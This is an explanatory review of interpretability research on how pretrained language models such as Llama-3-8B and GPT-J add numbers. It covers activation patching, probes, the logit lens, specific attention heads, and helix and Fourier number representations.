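# How pretrained language models do arithmetic: finding and testing the mechanisms

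## Background: arithmetic inside a transformer and the tools for studying it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Given "36+59=", most current models produce "95". They acquired some ability to add as training adjusted billions of numerical weights to improve their predictions, without anyone programming an addition routine. Mechanistic interpretability research aims to determine what calculations such weights perform. Arithmetic suits this research well because each prompt has exactly one right answer and researchers can easily generate thousands of prompts.

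A model can reach 95 in several ways, which people often confuse. It can answer in a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers that produces one token (a unit of text, here the whole number 95), without any written working. It can write out steps, such as "6+9 is 15, carry the 1", using a new forward pass for each token. Or it can send the sum to a calculator or a short program and copy the result.

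Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested how much written steps help eight leading models of 2025 do arithmetic on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. With long reasoning, GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications exactly right, using about 8,700 tokens on each. With minimal reasoning, it got 14.2% right, using about 21 tokens. Accuracy on addition and subtraction fell less, from 98.4% to 76.6%. Even with minimal reasoning, a long answer takes several tokens and therefore several forward passes, so these scores don't strictly measure what a model can do in a single pass. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the proprietary ones used them anyway.

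Letting a model run code greatly reduces its arithmetic errors but does not eliminate them. In *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro usually added numbers with a short Python script when it could run code. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the tool's answer.

What follows mainly concerns arithmetic done in a single forward pass, where the whole calculation happens inside the network and leaves no text to check. Written working also depends on this, because a model that writes "6+9 is 15" still has to produce the 15 in some forward pass.

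### From "36+59=" to "95"

Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, has a separate token for every integer up to 1000. It therefore receives four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. The numbers 36 and 59 are the operands, the numbers that go into the calculation. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and then passes the four vectors through 32 layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position by adding to it:

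h(next) = h + attention + MLP

Here h is the vector at one position before the layer, and h(next) is the vector after it. Each layer adds to this vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The attention term draws on the vectors at the same position and earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term depends only on h + attention at its own position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the equation to show that the vector after the last layer equals the original token vector plus every attention and MLP output along the way. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one part contributed to "95". The equation omits a rescaling step inside each layer, which for a given prompt mostly changes the size of the contributions.

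Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then adds a weighted combination of information from them to the current position's vector. A head at "=" that puts most of its weight on "59" brings information about 59 to the end of the prompt. The model needs this step because it predicts the answer from the vector at "=", which starts with no information about either operand.

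An MLP layer then transforms the information that has arrived. It computes thousands of intermediate values, called neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) writes the layer's output as a sum over these neurons, with each neuron's activation multiplied by its fixed output vector. A neuron that is strongly active on 36+59 therefore shifts the residual stream at "=" in the direction of its output vector, and some directions favour "95" over "94".

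After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "=" by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If "95" has the highest logit, the model answers correctly.

Pretrained language models usually add small numbers correctly. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% right, the older GPT-J 80.5%, and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), Llama-3-8B correctly answered about 99% of sums with three-digit answers in one token.

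### Columns, remainders and circles

The school method adds column by column from the right. For 36+59, 6+9 makes 15, so we write 5 and carry 1, and then 3+5+1 makes 9. A carry is the amount that passes to the next column on the left when a column's total exceeds 9. With two operands, it is always 0 or 1. One carry can cause another, so adding 1 to an operand can change every digit of the sum. For example, 46+53 is 99, but 47+53 is 100. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the operands, while any other digit can also depend on all the columns to its right.

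The ones digit of a sum is easy to find and can be written as a remainder. If two numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to 95, the ones digit is the remainder of 95 after division by 10, written 95 mod 10, which is 5. It equals (6+9) mod 10, so we can find it without the tens digits or the carry.

Remainders also have a geometric form. Choose a period T and place the number a on a circle at an angle of 360a/T degrees. With T = 10, each step of one unit is 36 degrees, and 36 lands at 216 degrees after three full turns, on the same spot as 6, 16 and 26. The number 59 lands at 324 degrees. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5, 15 and 95. Other periods pick out other properties of the same sum:

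| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Remainder of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 (odd) |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

A network can store an angle as two values, its cosine and sine. In complex notation, the point for a on a circle with period T is e^(2πia/T), and multiplying the points for a and b gives e^(2πi(a+b)/T), the point for their sum. Kreitner and colleagues, who analyse an artificial number encoding of this kind, note that addition then needs no carrying. However, neighbouring numbers are harder to distinguish on a circle with a longer period. The numbers 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, whereas neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10. A coarse reading of the large circle combined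 with a reading of the small one would determine the answer.

This is relevant to trained models because Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe the number vectors in their three models quite well with circles of exactly these four periods plus a straight line, a shape they call a helix. The evidence that models also add by combining the angles is more contested.

### Whole numbers or single digits

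Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 represent short numbers such as 36 as single tokens, while Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split them into digits. A model that splits numbers into digits receives six tokens for the same prompt (3, 6, +, 5, 9, =) and needs two forward passes to answer, one for "9" and one for "5".

A model that writes one digit at a time has only ten digits to choose from in each pass, but the first digit is still difficult because the model must work out the carry from a column it has not yet written. Here, the tens column alone gives 3+5 = 8, and the correct digit is 9 only because the units column carries. A whole-number model must instead produce both digits at once.

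Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that the two formats amount to different learning problems. During training, a digit-by-digit model gets a separate error signal for each digit, while a whole-number model gets a single signal for the whole token, which doesn't show which digit was wrong. They trained four-layer transformers from scratch on three-digit addition, with the digits reversed so that carries moved in the order the digits were written. They also trained models that took input in one format and answered in the other. From the training curves, they conclude that the output format matters far more than the input format.

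The final accuracies fit that conclusion less well. Among the best checkpoints, models that used digits throughout reached 100% and models that used whole numbers throughout reached 85.3%. But models that received digits and answered in whole numbers reached 98.9%, much closer to the all-digit models than the theory would suggest. Still, a mechanism found in Llama 3 need not exist in Gemma 2, because the two models have to finish different amounts of work in one pass.

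The newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have single tokens only for numbers of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), and they split longer numbers into several tokens. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split them into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4. Splits like this cause additional errors on long numbers.

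### Patching, ablation, probes and the logit lens

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one from another prompt. For example, a researcher runs "36+59=" and stores the vector at the first operand, then runs "31+59=", inserts the stored vector in the same place, and checks whether the logit of "95" rises. Kantamneni and Tegmark average this rise over 100 pairs of prompts. Nikankin and colleagues patch in the opposite direction. They take a problem the model gets right, such as "226−68=", insert values from an unrelated one, such as "21+17=", and measure how much probability the right answer loses and the unrelated answer gains. This tests whether the model was relying on the patched part, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark's method tests whether the part is enough to bring the answer back in that setting.

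Patching can be quite precise. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified neurons whose activity tracked the units digits of the operands. For example, when the model was computing 347+231=578, they replaced these neurons' activity with their activity on 261+512=773. The output became 573, with only the last digit changed. Across 200 such pairs in Llama-3-8B, the swap produced the intended hybrid answer 51% of the time, which is far above chance but means it failed on about half the pairs.

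Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. On "36+59=", one could replace the output of a single MLP layer at "=" with its average over hundreds of sums and see whether "95" still comes first. Researchers also ablate everything except a chosen subset of components, called a circuit, to see whether the subset suffices. Nikankin and colleagues did this for the four basic operations in Llama-3-8B and scored the circuit as

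faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

where each term is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. "Nothing" means that every component is at its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average. This is a statement about relative logits, and a circuit with that score does not necessarily get 96% of sums right.

Ablation can miss components that do the same job. If two components both supply the last digit of 95, removing only one may not change the model's answer. Barez and colleagues cite this redundancy as one reason circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

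A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's internal vectors. For 36+59, researchers might train a probe on the "=" vectors from many other sums, then check whether it outputs 95 when given the "=" vector from 36+59. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes to choose among 1,000 possible answers. The probes succeeded only at the final position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards. In their tokenization experiment, Baeumel and colleagues probed for digits the model had not yet written. With reversed digits, where no carry arrives from an unwritten column, probes for the answer's second digit had near-chance accuracy in the digit-writing models, at 11% and 12%. With digits in the normal order, accuracy rose to 29% and 69%, as expected if the carry forces the model to look ahead.

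The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the model stopped there. It shows how the rank of "95" changes from layer to layer. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) used it on GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 44 layers. For sums with operands and results below 100, the right answer appeared as early as layer 26 and became consistently top-ranked around layers 32 to 34. For larger numbers, it emerged around layers 35 to 40 and rose sharply only in the last layer.

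The lens decodes intermediate vectors as if they had the same format as the final one, but often they don't. After the attention steps in GPT-NeoX-20B, it showed only one of the two operands as its top reading in 64% of prompts. No model can add reliably from one operand, so the other was presumably present in a form the lens missed.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Probes and the logit lens show what information an observer can extract from a vector, but not whether later layers use it. For example, a probe at "=" may detect that 36 is even when nothing in the later layers depends on evenness. Barez and colleagues call this the probe causality problem and recommend treating a successful probe as a hypothesis to test with an intervention.

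The problem is worse for addition because a linear probe can do the addition itself. Suppose the vector at "=" contains the value of 36 along one direction and the value of 59 along another. A linear probe can add the two and output 95, even though the model has not yet added them. The usual safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and compare accuracies, which detects probes that memorize noise but not probes that add. So the fact that a probe can read the answer at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B is weak evidence on its own that the model has computed it by then. The patching results for the MLP layers from layer 16 onward are stronger evidence.

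Failure to decode is no more conclusive, since a simple probe can miss information in a complicated format. To test use directly, a researcher can erase what the probe found. If w is the direction along which the probe reads a property, then

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

is the same vector with that direction removed. If the model now gets 36+59 wrong where it was right before, the direction mattered (or the erasure damaged something else along with it). If nothing changes, the model may have had a second copy.

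Observation and intervention can locate the same information at very different layers, as work on GPT-NeoX-20B shows. The logit lens gave the plus sign a probability of 0.99 at the final position after the attention step of layer 37. Baeumel and colleagues then swapped attention outputs between "78+62=" and "78−62=". Swapping at layer 14 alone cut the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%, so information about the operator was already affecting the computation more than twenty layers before the lens showed it clearly. Their other swap, between "78+62=" and "78+93=", traced the second operand in the same way. It could not trace the first, because both prompts begin with 78 and patching only detects what differs between two prompts.

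## Finding where the operands and the operator go

To answer "36+59=", a model must get information about 36, 59 and the plus sign to the final position. Researchers trace the route by collecting prompts that the model answers correctly and pairing each with a counterfactual prompt, such as "21+31=". They patch activations from the counterfactual run into the original run, one component and position at a time, and measure how the answer changes. The components with the largest effects form a candidate circuit, which researchers test by ablating all the other components.

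A common score for the shift comes from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. If r is the right answer and r′ is the answer to the counterfactual prompt, the effect of a patch is

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where P is a probability before the patch and P\* is the probability after it. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 95 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of 52 from 0.01 to 0.05. The two terms are 4 and 2, so E is 3. Because both terms are ratios, tiny probabilities can dominate. Raising 52 from 0.0001 to 0.01 makes the first term 99, even if the model still answers 95. Stolfo and colleagues checked their results with log probabilities, and Nikankin and colleagues, who adopted the score, checked theirs with logits. In both cases the same components came out on top.

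### What the choice of prompts adds or hides

Comparing two prompts that differ only in the operator, such as "44+22=" and "44−22=", shows where information about the operator goes, but not information about the operands. Comparing prompts that differ only in the operands shows only where operand information goes. Nikankin and colleagues drew the second prompt at random, so their scores combine the effects of the operator and the operands.

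Few-shot examples, which are solved problems placed before the question, help weak models. Stolfo and colleagues used two per question, and GPT-J still got only 67.8% right. But examples bring in components that have little to do with arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues used no examples, to keep such components out of their circuit. Examples also show the operation, so information about the operator could come from them instead of the question. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used four examples of addition with answers off by one, and patching in Gemma-2 9B picked up information flowing from the examples to the last "=".

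Restricting the data to correct answers reduces noise, but the circuit then describes only the model's successes. If a model solves 30% of the problems of some type, the ones it solves may be unusual. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction by tracing what makes a model prefer the answer it gives to one prompt over the answer it gives to another, whether or not either answer is correct.

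When every answer is a single token, researchers can measure the outcome as one probability, but they have to leave out large numbers. Nikankin and colleagues could use results up to about 1,000 in Llama 3 and 520 in GPT-J and Pythia. The original LLaMA 7B splits numbers into digits, so Stolfo and colleagues used only one-digit results with that model. Number words limit the range further in GPT-J, which splits those above "twenty" into several tokens, but researchers can use them to test whether the same components still matter when the prompt has no numerals.

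### From the operands to the answer in GPT-J

Stolfo and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They used six phrasings per operation, from "How much is 11 plus 7?" to bare symbols, and 50 pairs of prompts for each. Patching had large effects at the operands in the first layer's MLP, and at the final position in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. They proposed that early layers process each number, attention copies the information to the final position, and later MLPs produce the result.

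The patching map alone can't establish the last step, because the late MLPs might only pass the operands along. Stolfo and colleagues therefore patched between problems with different operands but the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. A component that carries operands should still have an effect in this test, while one that carries the result should not. With the answer held fixed, the final-position MLPs in the second half of the model accounted for much less of the total MLP effect (on a log scale). Their share fell from 40.2% to 4.4% in GPT-J, from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B, and from 36.1% to 7.5% in LLaMA 7B. The pattern of attention effects kept its shape, peaking at layer 13 in both conditions. This is good evidence that attention carries operands and the late MLPs contribute information about the result.

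Changing the operator while keeping the operands fixed revealed a parallel route, which began at the operator's own token.

### Three attention heads in Llama-3-8B

Stolfo and colleagues treated each layer's attention as a unit, while Nikankin and colleagues studied individual heads, using 100 prompts per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to test it. Of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads, six were enough for each of addition, subtraction and division, with faithfulness of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. These circuits include every MLP layer, so the scores show that few heads matter, but not that the calculation itself is compact.

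Three heads appear in the circuits for all four operators. At "=", head L16H21 (head 21 of layer 16, counting from 0) attends to the first operand, L15H13 to the second, and L2H2 to the operator. The circuit worked as well as before when the researchers blocked all earlier attention into the second operand's position, so L15H13 was evidently copying information about that operand alone, not a partial result that had already formed there.

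That information includes the token's numerical properties as well as its identity. At the operand positions, for example, one neuron in the first MLP fires for numbers near 17 or 170, and another fires for numbers ending in 8. Later layers can use these properties once attention has copied them to the end.

The timing also fits this explanation. Each Llama layer runs attention before the MLP, so the layer 16 MLP is the first that can use both operands as delivered by these heads. Nikankin and colleagues' probes begin to read the answer at the same layer.

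Evidence from another model, GPT-NeoX-20B, supports the same split between attention and MLPs. When Baeumel and colleagues applied the logit lens at the final position, the operands appeared among the top tokens after some attention steps, but never after an MLP.

### How little communication is enough

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, used three restrictions to test how much communication between positions they could remove before a model stopped getting sums right.

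They first delayed any mixing of information about specific operands. After a chosen number of layers, they replaced the vector at each position t with an average:

h̃(t) = average of h(t) over prompts with the same token at t, the same operators and random other operands

For "36+59=", the vector at 59 is replaced by its average over prompts such as "12+59=" and "83+59=". The average still encodes that 59 is the second operand of an addition, but nothing about 36. The vector at "=" encodes that the prompt is an addition, but nothing about either number. The researchers then allowed only the last position to attend to the others. Finally, they limited this attention to a few layers, after which the last position had to complete the computation without attending to the others. Every position kept access to the beginning-of-text token, because performance collapsed without it.

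Mamidanna and colleagues developed the method on sums of three numbers, A+B+C, in Llama-3-8B. The delay could cover layers 0 to 14, but extending it by one more layer destroyed performance. Two layers of transfer, 15 and 16, were then enough. The resulting "All-for-One" subgraph correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right. They also call this percentage faithfulness, but it is stricter than Nikankin and colleagues' ratio of logits because it gives no credit when the correct answer is a close second.

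Llama-3.1-8B kept at least 96.7% of its correct answers on all four combinations of plus and minus with three operands. Llama-3-8B kept at least 94.4% on three of them but only 31.2% on A−B+C, which the full model solves just 29.6% of the time. Results with two operands were more mixed. The table gives the share of correct answers that the subgraph kept, with the full model's accuracy in brackets:

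| Model | A+B | A−B | A×B | A÷B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.4% (96.2%) | 98.7% (89.9%) | 71.0% (93.7%) | 88.7% (96.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1% (95.3%) | 88.9% (51.8%) | 50.3% (73.7%) | 77.9% (81.4%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.0% (58.4%) | 55.1% (22.6%) | 78.0% (13.1%) | 49.0% (22.0%) |
| GPT-J | 64.7% (55.9%) | 50.6% (35.7%) | 79.4% (31.6%) | 44.0% (31.3%) |

The transfer had to start earlier and span more layers in Pythia (layers 9 to 15) and GPT-J (layers 9 to 16). Their multiplication scores look good partly because they cover only the few problems each model could already solve. Pythia could solve 13% of the problems and kept 78% of those.

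Prompt wording had a large effect. Llama-3-8B's subgraph kept every correct answer on "The sum of A and B is", compared with 85.4% on "A+B=". On a word problem about John's and Jane's cookies, it kept only 0.5% of correct answers for addition and 2.0% for subtraction, and on a short Python program, 0.1% and 2.0%. The full model solved at least 99.4% of the problems with each wording. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the word problem and the program require additional components to understand language or code. But the averages preserve the wording and vary only the numbers, so information about the numbers may instead be passing through other tokens, perhaps nearby words or variable names.

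They also tested the unrestricted Llama-3-8B by blocking the last position's attention to the other tokens, one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 hurt every task, and blocking layer 16 hurt all but two. On A+B+C, the model kept 98.8% accuracy after losing 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers. Among the five remaining heads, L16H21 attended to the first operand, L15H13 to the second, and L15H3 to the third. Nikankin and colleagues had found the same roles for L16H21 and L15H13 using different methods, which makes this one of the firmer results about arithmetic in a pretrained model.

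The averaging keeps the operator fixed, so the vector at "=" already contains the operator when the delay ends. The experiment therefore constrains only when the operands must arrive, and the long delay is consistent with the operator head L2H2 acting in layer 2.

The delayed layers are also necessary. Copying the original token vectors straight to the end of the delay reduced the score to zero, as did letting each position attend only to itself and the beginning-of-text token. The early layers apparently have to encode the type of problem, even if they do not combine its numbers.

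For A+B+C, a model could compute A+B at the second operand and add C later. The subgraph shows that Llama-3-8B can get the answer without doing so. The full model might still compute this partial sum in normal use, because removing it would not change the answer if it were redundant. The logit lens gives similar results for the full model and the subgraph, which makes it less likely that the restrictions caused the model to compute the answer differently.

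### After the operands arrive

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* studies three-digit sums in Llama-3-8B. Yao Yan took pairs of problems and replaced the first problem's residual stream with the second's, either at the last position or at all earlier positions. Through the 16th layer, replacing the earlier positions made the model give the second problem's answer about 99% of the time. From the 17th layer on, replacing the last position alone did so every time. Removing attention from the 17th layer onward reduced accuracy to about zero, while removing it from the 18th onward left accuracy at 99.9% or higher.

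The paper places the boundary at layer 16 in some passages and layer 17 in others. Both experiments fit the 17th layer. This is layer 16 when counting from 0, so it is the second of Mamidanna and colleagues' two transfer layers. In the 15 layers after it, the MLPs can finish the sum at a single position.

Yan then tried to edit individual digits of the answer. To find a direction for "tens digit 5", he averaged the last-position vectors for sums with that digit and subtracted the average for sums with other tens digits but the same hundreds digit. Subtracting the direction for 2 and adding the direction for 5 should turn 423 into 453. The edits worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit as the answer being edited, but mostly failed when they came from sums with a different hundreds digit.

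The directions turned out to vary in an orderly way. Yan compared directions for the sum of the operands' ones digits across problems with different tens digits. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28. A single rotation per pair of contexts, which moved all the directions together, brought it back to about 0.99. Rotated directions also restored most of the failed edits, while random rotations did not. (These rotations translate between contexts and are separate from the proposal that models add by rotating numbers on circles.)

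The edits are weaker confirmation than they appear because Yan fitted each rotation using directions from the target context. A rotated direction therefore nearly matches one already known to work there. Fitting the rotation on some digits and editing others would be a harder test. The good fit does show that the digits keep roughly the same arrangement relative to one another across contexts.

In an earlier paper, *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) used only probes and the logit lens to divide addition in the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B into four stages. Probes could distinguish a+b, b+a and a+a by about layer 14. Carries and the sum became readable between layers 14 and 19, and the separate digits of the sum were reliably readable only after about layer 28. The correct answer first became the logit lens's top prediction between layers 23 and 31.

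Oddly, the sum is readable at layer 19, but its digits are not readable until layer 28. The probes for the sum distinguished values within ranges such as 500 to 509, where only the last digit changes, and had 400 examples of each value. The digit probes had only 1,000 problems in all, spread over many three-digit sums. The gap may therefore come from this difference in data rather than from a separate stage of processing. Yan acknowledges that these methods show only correlations, so the four stages have not been tested as a sequence of calculations.

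### Why the layer numbers differ

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once we compare the same model and the same event:

| Model | Event | Layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Largest attention effects | 11–18 | Stolfo and colleagues |
| GPT-J | Sufficient transfer | 9–16 | Mamidanna and colleagues |
| GPT-J | Probe reads the answer | from 17 | Nikankin and colleagues |
| GPT-J | Largest late MLP effects | 19–20 | Stolfo and colleagues |
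| Llama-3-8B | Sufficient transfer | 15–16 | Mamidanna and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | Probe reads the answer | from 16 | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Probe reads the sum almost perfectly | from 19 | Yan |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Answer first tops the logit lens | 23–31 | Yan |

The last two rows do not conflict, because a probe can decode an answer well before the model has put it in the format that the unembedding matrix needs. The results for GPT-J's transfer layers differ more substantially. Stolfo and colleagues used few-shot prompts and measured where attention had the largest effects, while Mamidanna and colleagues used bare sums and looked for a range of layers that was enough to produce correct answers. Their subgraph kept only 64.7% of GPT-J's correct additions, so its boundaries are approximate.

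### Telling the calculation from the prompt format

Researchers can check whether a circuit belongs to the calculation by changing the task but keeping numbers in the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a number, such as how many pens Paul has, and asked the model to retrieve it. The late MLPs accounted for 40.2% of the MLP effect in arithmetic but only 8.7% in this task. At layer 19, the 400 most important neurons for arithmetic with numerals overlapped by 50% with those for arithmetic in words, but by less than 25% with those for retrieving a number. Chance overlap would be about 10%. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across five models, with circuits grouping by task more than by the surface form of the input.

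Another check is to find a circuit with one kind of prompt and test it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this with five pairs of addition formats in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In three pairs, each circuit worked on the other format. In the other two, only one of the circuits did. For example, a circuit for three-operand sums also worked on two-operand sums, but the two-operand circuit did not work on three-operand sums. These differences would not appear if each circuit were tested only on the kind of prompt used to find it.

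High faithfulness doesn't guarantee a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition with an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, so a researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily mistake two mechanisms for one.

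A model's accuracy and the units it relies on can both depend on whether a problem is written in numerals or words. Across 13 models, de Varda and colleagues found a median accuracy on addition and subtraction of 87.4% in numerals, 36.4% in English words and 6.8% in Italian words. For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to a model's preference between its answer to a problem and its answer to the same problem with plus and minus swapped. Of the units in either the English or the numeral set, 14.5% were in both, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance. For Italian and numerals, the figure was 6.9%. When a problem written in words barely engaged the numeral units, the model almost always got it wrong. Strong engagement made a correct answer more likely but did not guarantee one.

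The late part of the calculation seems to transfer between formats better than the routing does. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models. From layer 16 onward, a compact set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors. They conclude that the failures came from the wrong activity in shared neurons rather than from separate circuits.

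But the copied activity may already contain the answer, so the repair does not show where the failed run first went wrong. The operands may never have reached those neurons properly. That would be consistent with the All-for-One subgraph's failure on word problems and code, where the late MLPs were intact but the permitted routes did not bring them enough information.

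## Reading how a single number is represented

Once attention heads have copied the operands to the final position, the later layers can only work with what those vectors contain about 36 and 59. To find out what that is, researchers collect a model's vectors for many numbers and look for a formula that turns a number into its vector. There are four main candidates:

| Code | Coordinates of 36 |
|---|---|
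| Line | one value that grows with the number, such as 36 itself or log₂ 36 = 5.17 |
| Separate digits | 108° for the tens digit 3 and 216° for the ones digit 6, each on its own ten-step circle |
| Fourier features | 0°, 72°, 216° and 129.6° on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 |
| Helix | the same four circles plus a line |

Encoding a number on a line uses one direction in the residual stream and encoding it on a circle uses two, so a vector with thousands of dimensions can hold several codes at once.

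### A line gives the approximate size

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes to read numbers of 2 to 10 digits from LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B as the models answered addition questions. Because the numbers varied so much in size, the probes predicted a logarithm:

log₂ x ≈ w·h + b

The predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half were within 1% of the true number. Both are possible because the numbers span such a wide range. A probe that was typically off by 0.5 in log₂ x would misjudge the number by about 40%, but its R² (the share of variance it explains) would still exceed 0.99.

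Zhu and colleagues also pushed Mistral-7B's vectors in layers 14 to 19 along the direction their probe used for the answer, and the model gave a larger answer 73% of the time. Any larger number counted as a success, so the result links that direction to the answer's size but not to its exact value.

Numbers are probably spaced unevenly along the line. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that larger numbers are closer together, much as on a logarithmic scale. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the logarithm of a number's size explains 55–63% of the variance in the distances between number vectors, while the number of digits explains 8–15%. A smooth logarithmic curve is almost straight over short stretches, so linear probes can still fit it well.

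A line would also be a poor basis for exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, but the typical error was still about 1.6. When they added numbers along this line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, whereas GPT-J got more than 80%.

### Errors that are close in digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) found that when Llama-3-8B added four to eight numbers incorrectly, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the ones digit. For 132+238+324+139, which is 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Across 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. GPT-4o made similar errors on longer sums. If a model stored numbers only on a line, its wrong answers should instead cluster around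 the right one.

In another test, Llama-3-8B had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. If the model represented numbers as points on a line, it should find numbers easier to tell apart when they are farther apart, so 121 and 171 should be easier than 121 and 122. But it got 94% right when the ones digit differed, 97% for the tens digit and 92% for the hundreds digit.

This is good evidence against a line as the only code, but weaker evidence for separate digits. Adding seven numbers takes many steps, and the errors could come from any of them. A model with Fourier features would also miss by a multiple of 10 if it misread the large circle but read the period-10 circle correctly. Models may well use a mixture of codes. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that models' ratings of how similar two numbers are reflect both the similarity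 of their digit strings and the distance between their logarithms.

Levy and Geva then looked for the digits directly. For a digit d in base b, they trained a probe to predict the point

[cos(2πd/b), sin(2πd/b)]

and rounded the result to the nearest digit. They trained on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of test numbers in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onward. The two models agree closely even though Llama receives 375 as one token and Mistral receives three. Base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and no other base from 2 to 14 exceeded 16%. A single circle with 2,000 positions got less than 1% right.

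However, these probes can't distinguish a tens-digit circle from a Fourier circle with period 100. On the tens-digit circle, 30 to 39 are all at 108° and 40 is at 144°. On the Fourier circle, adding 1 moves a number by 3.6°, so 30 to 39 run from 108° to 140.4°. A linear probe can rotate the Fourier circle back by 16.2°, which puts each of these ten numbers closer to 108° than to any other digit's position. The probe would then read the tens digit perfectly from a model that doesn't represent it separately.

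Levy and Geva tested whether Llama-3-8B uses the digit circles by rotating one of them half a turn at layer 3 while the model processed prompts such as "375+0=". Half a turn adds 5 to a digit (modulo 10), so changing the tens digit should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds and ones digits and 10% for the tens, and came close about half the time. A comparable edit along a line worked less than 1% of the time. The circles clearly matter, but the success rate is low enough that the model may also hold second copies of the number or use a somewhat different code.

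### Finding periods with a Fourier transform

A Fourier transform can find repeating patterns without assuming a base. Researchers list the vectors e(n) in numerical order, from 0 to N−1, and compute

F(k) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) e^(−2πikn/N)

A large F(k) means that the vectors vary with period N/k. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, applied this analysis to GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that they had fine-tuned on addition. Its number embeddings, the vectors that number tokens have before the first layer, had peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The period 2.5 is a quarter of 10, and such fractions appear when a pattern repeats every ten numbers but is not a pure sine wave. Embeddings from other pretrained models had similar peaks.

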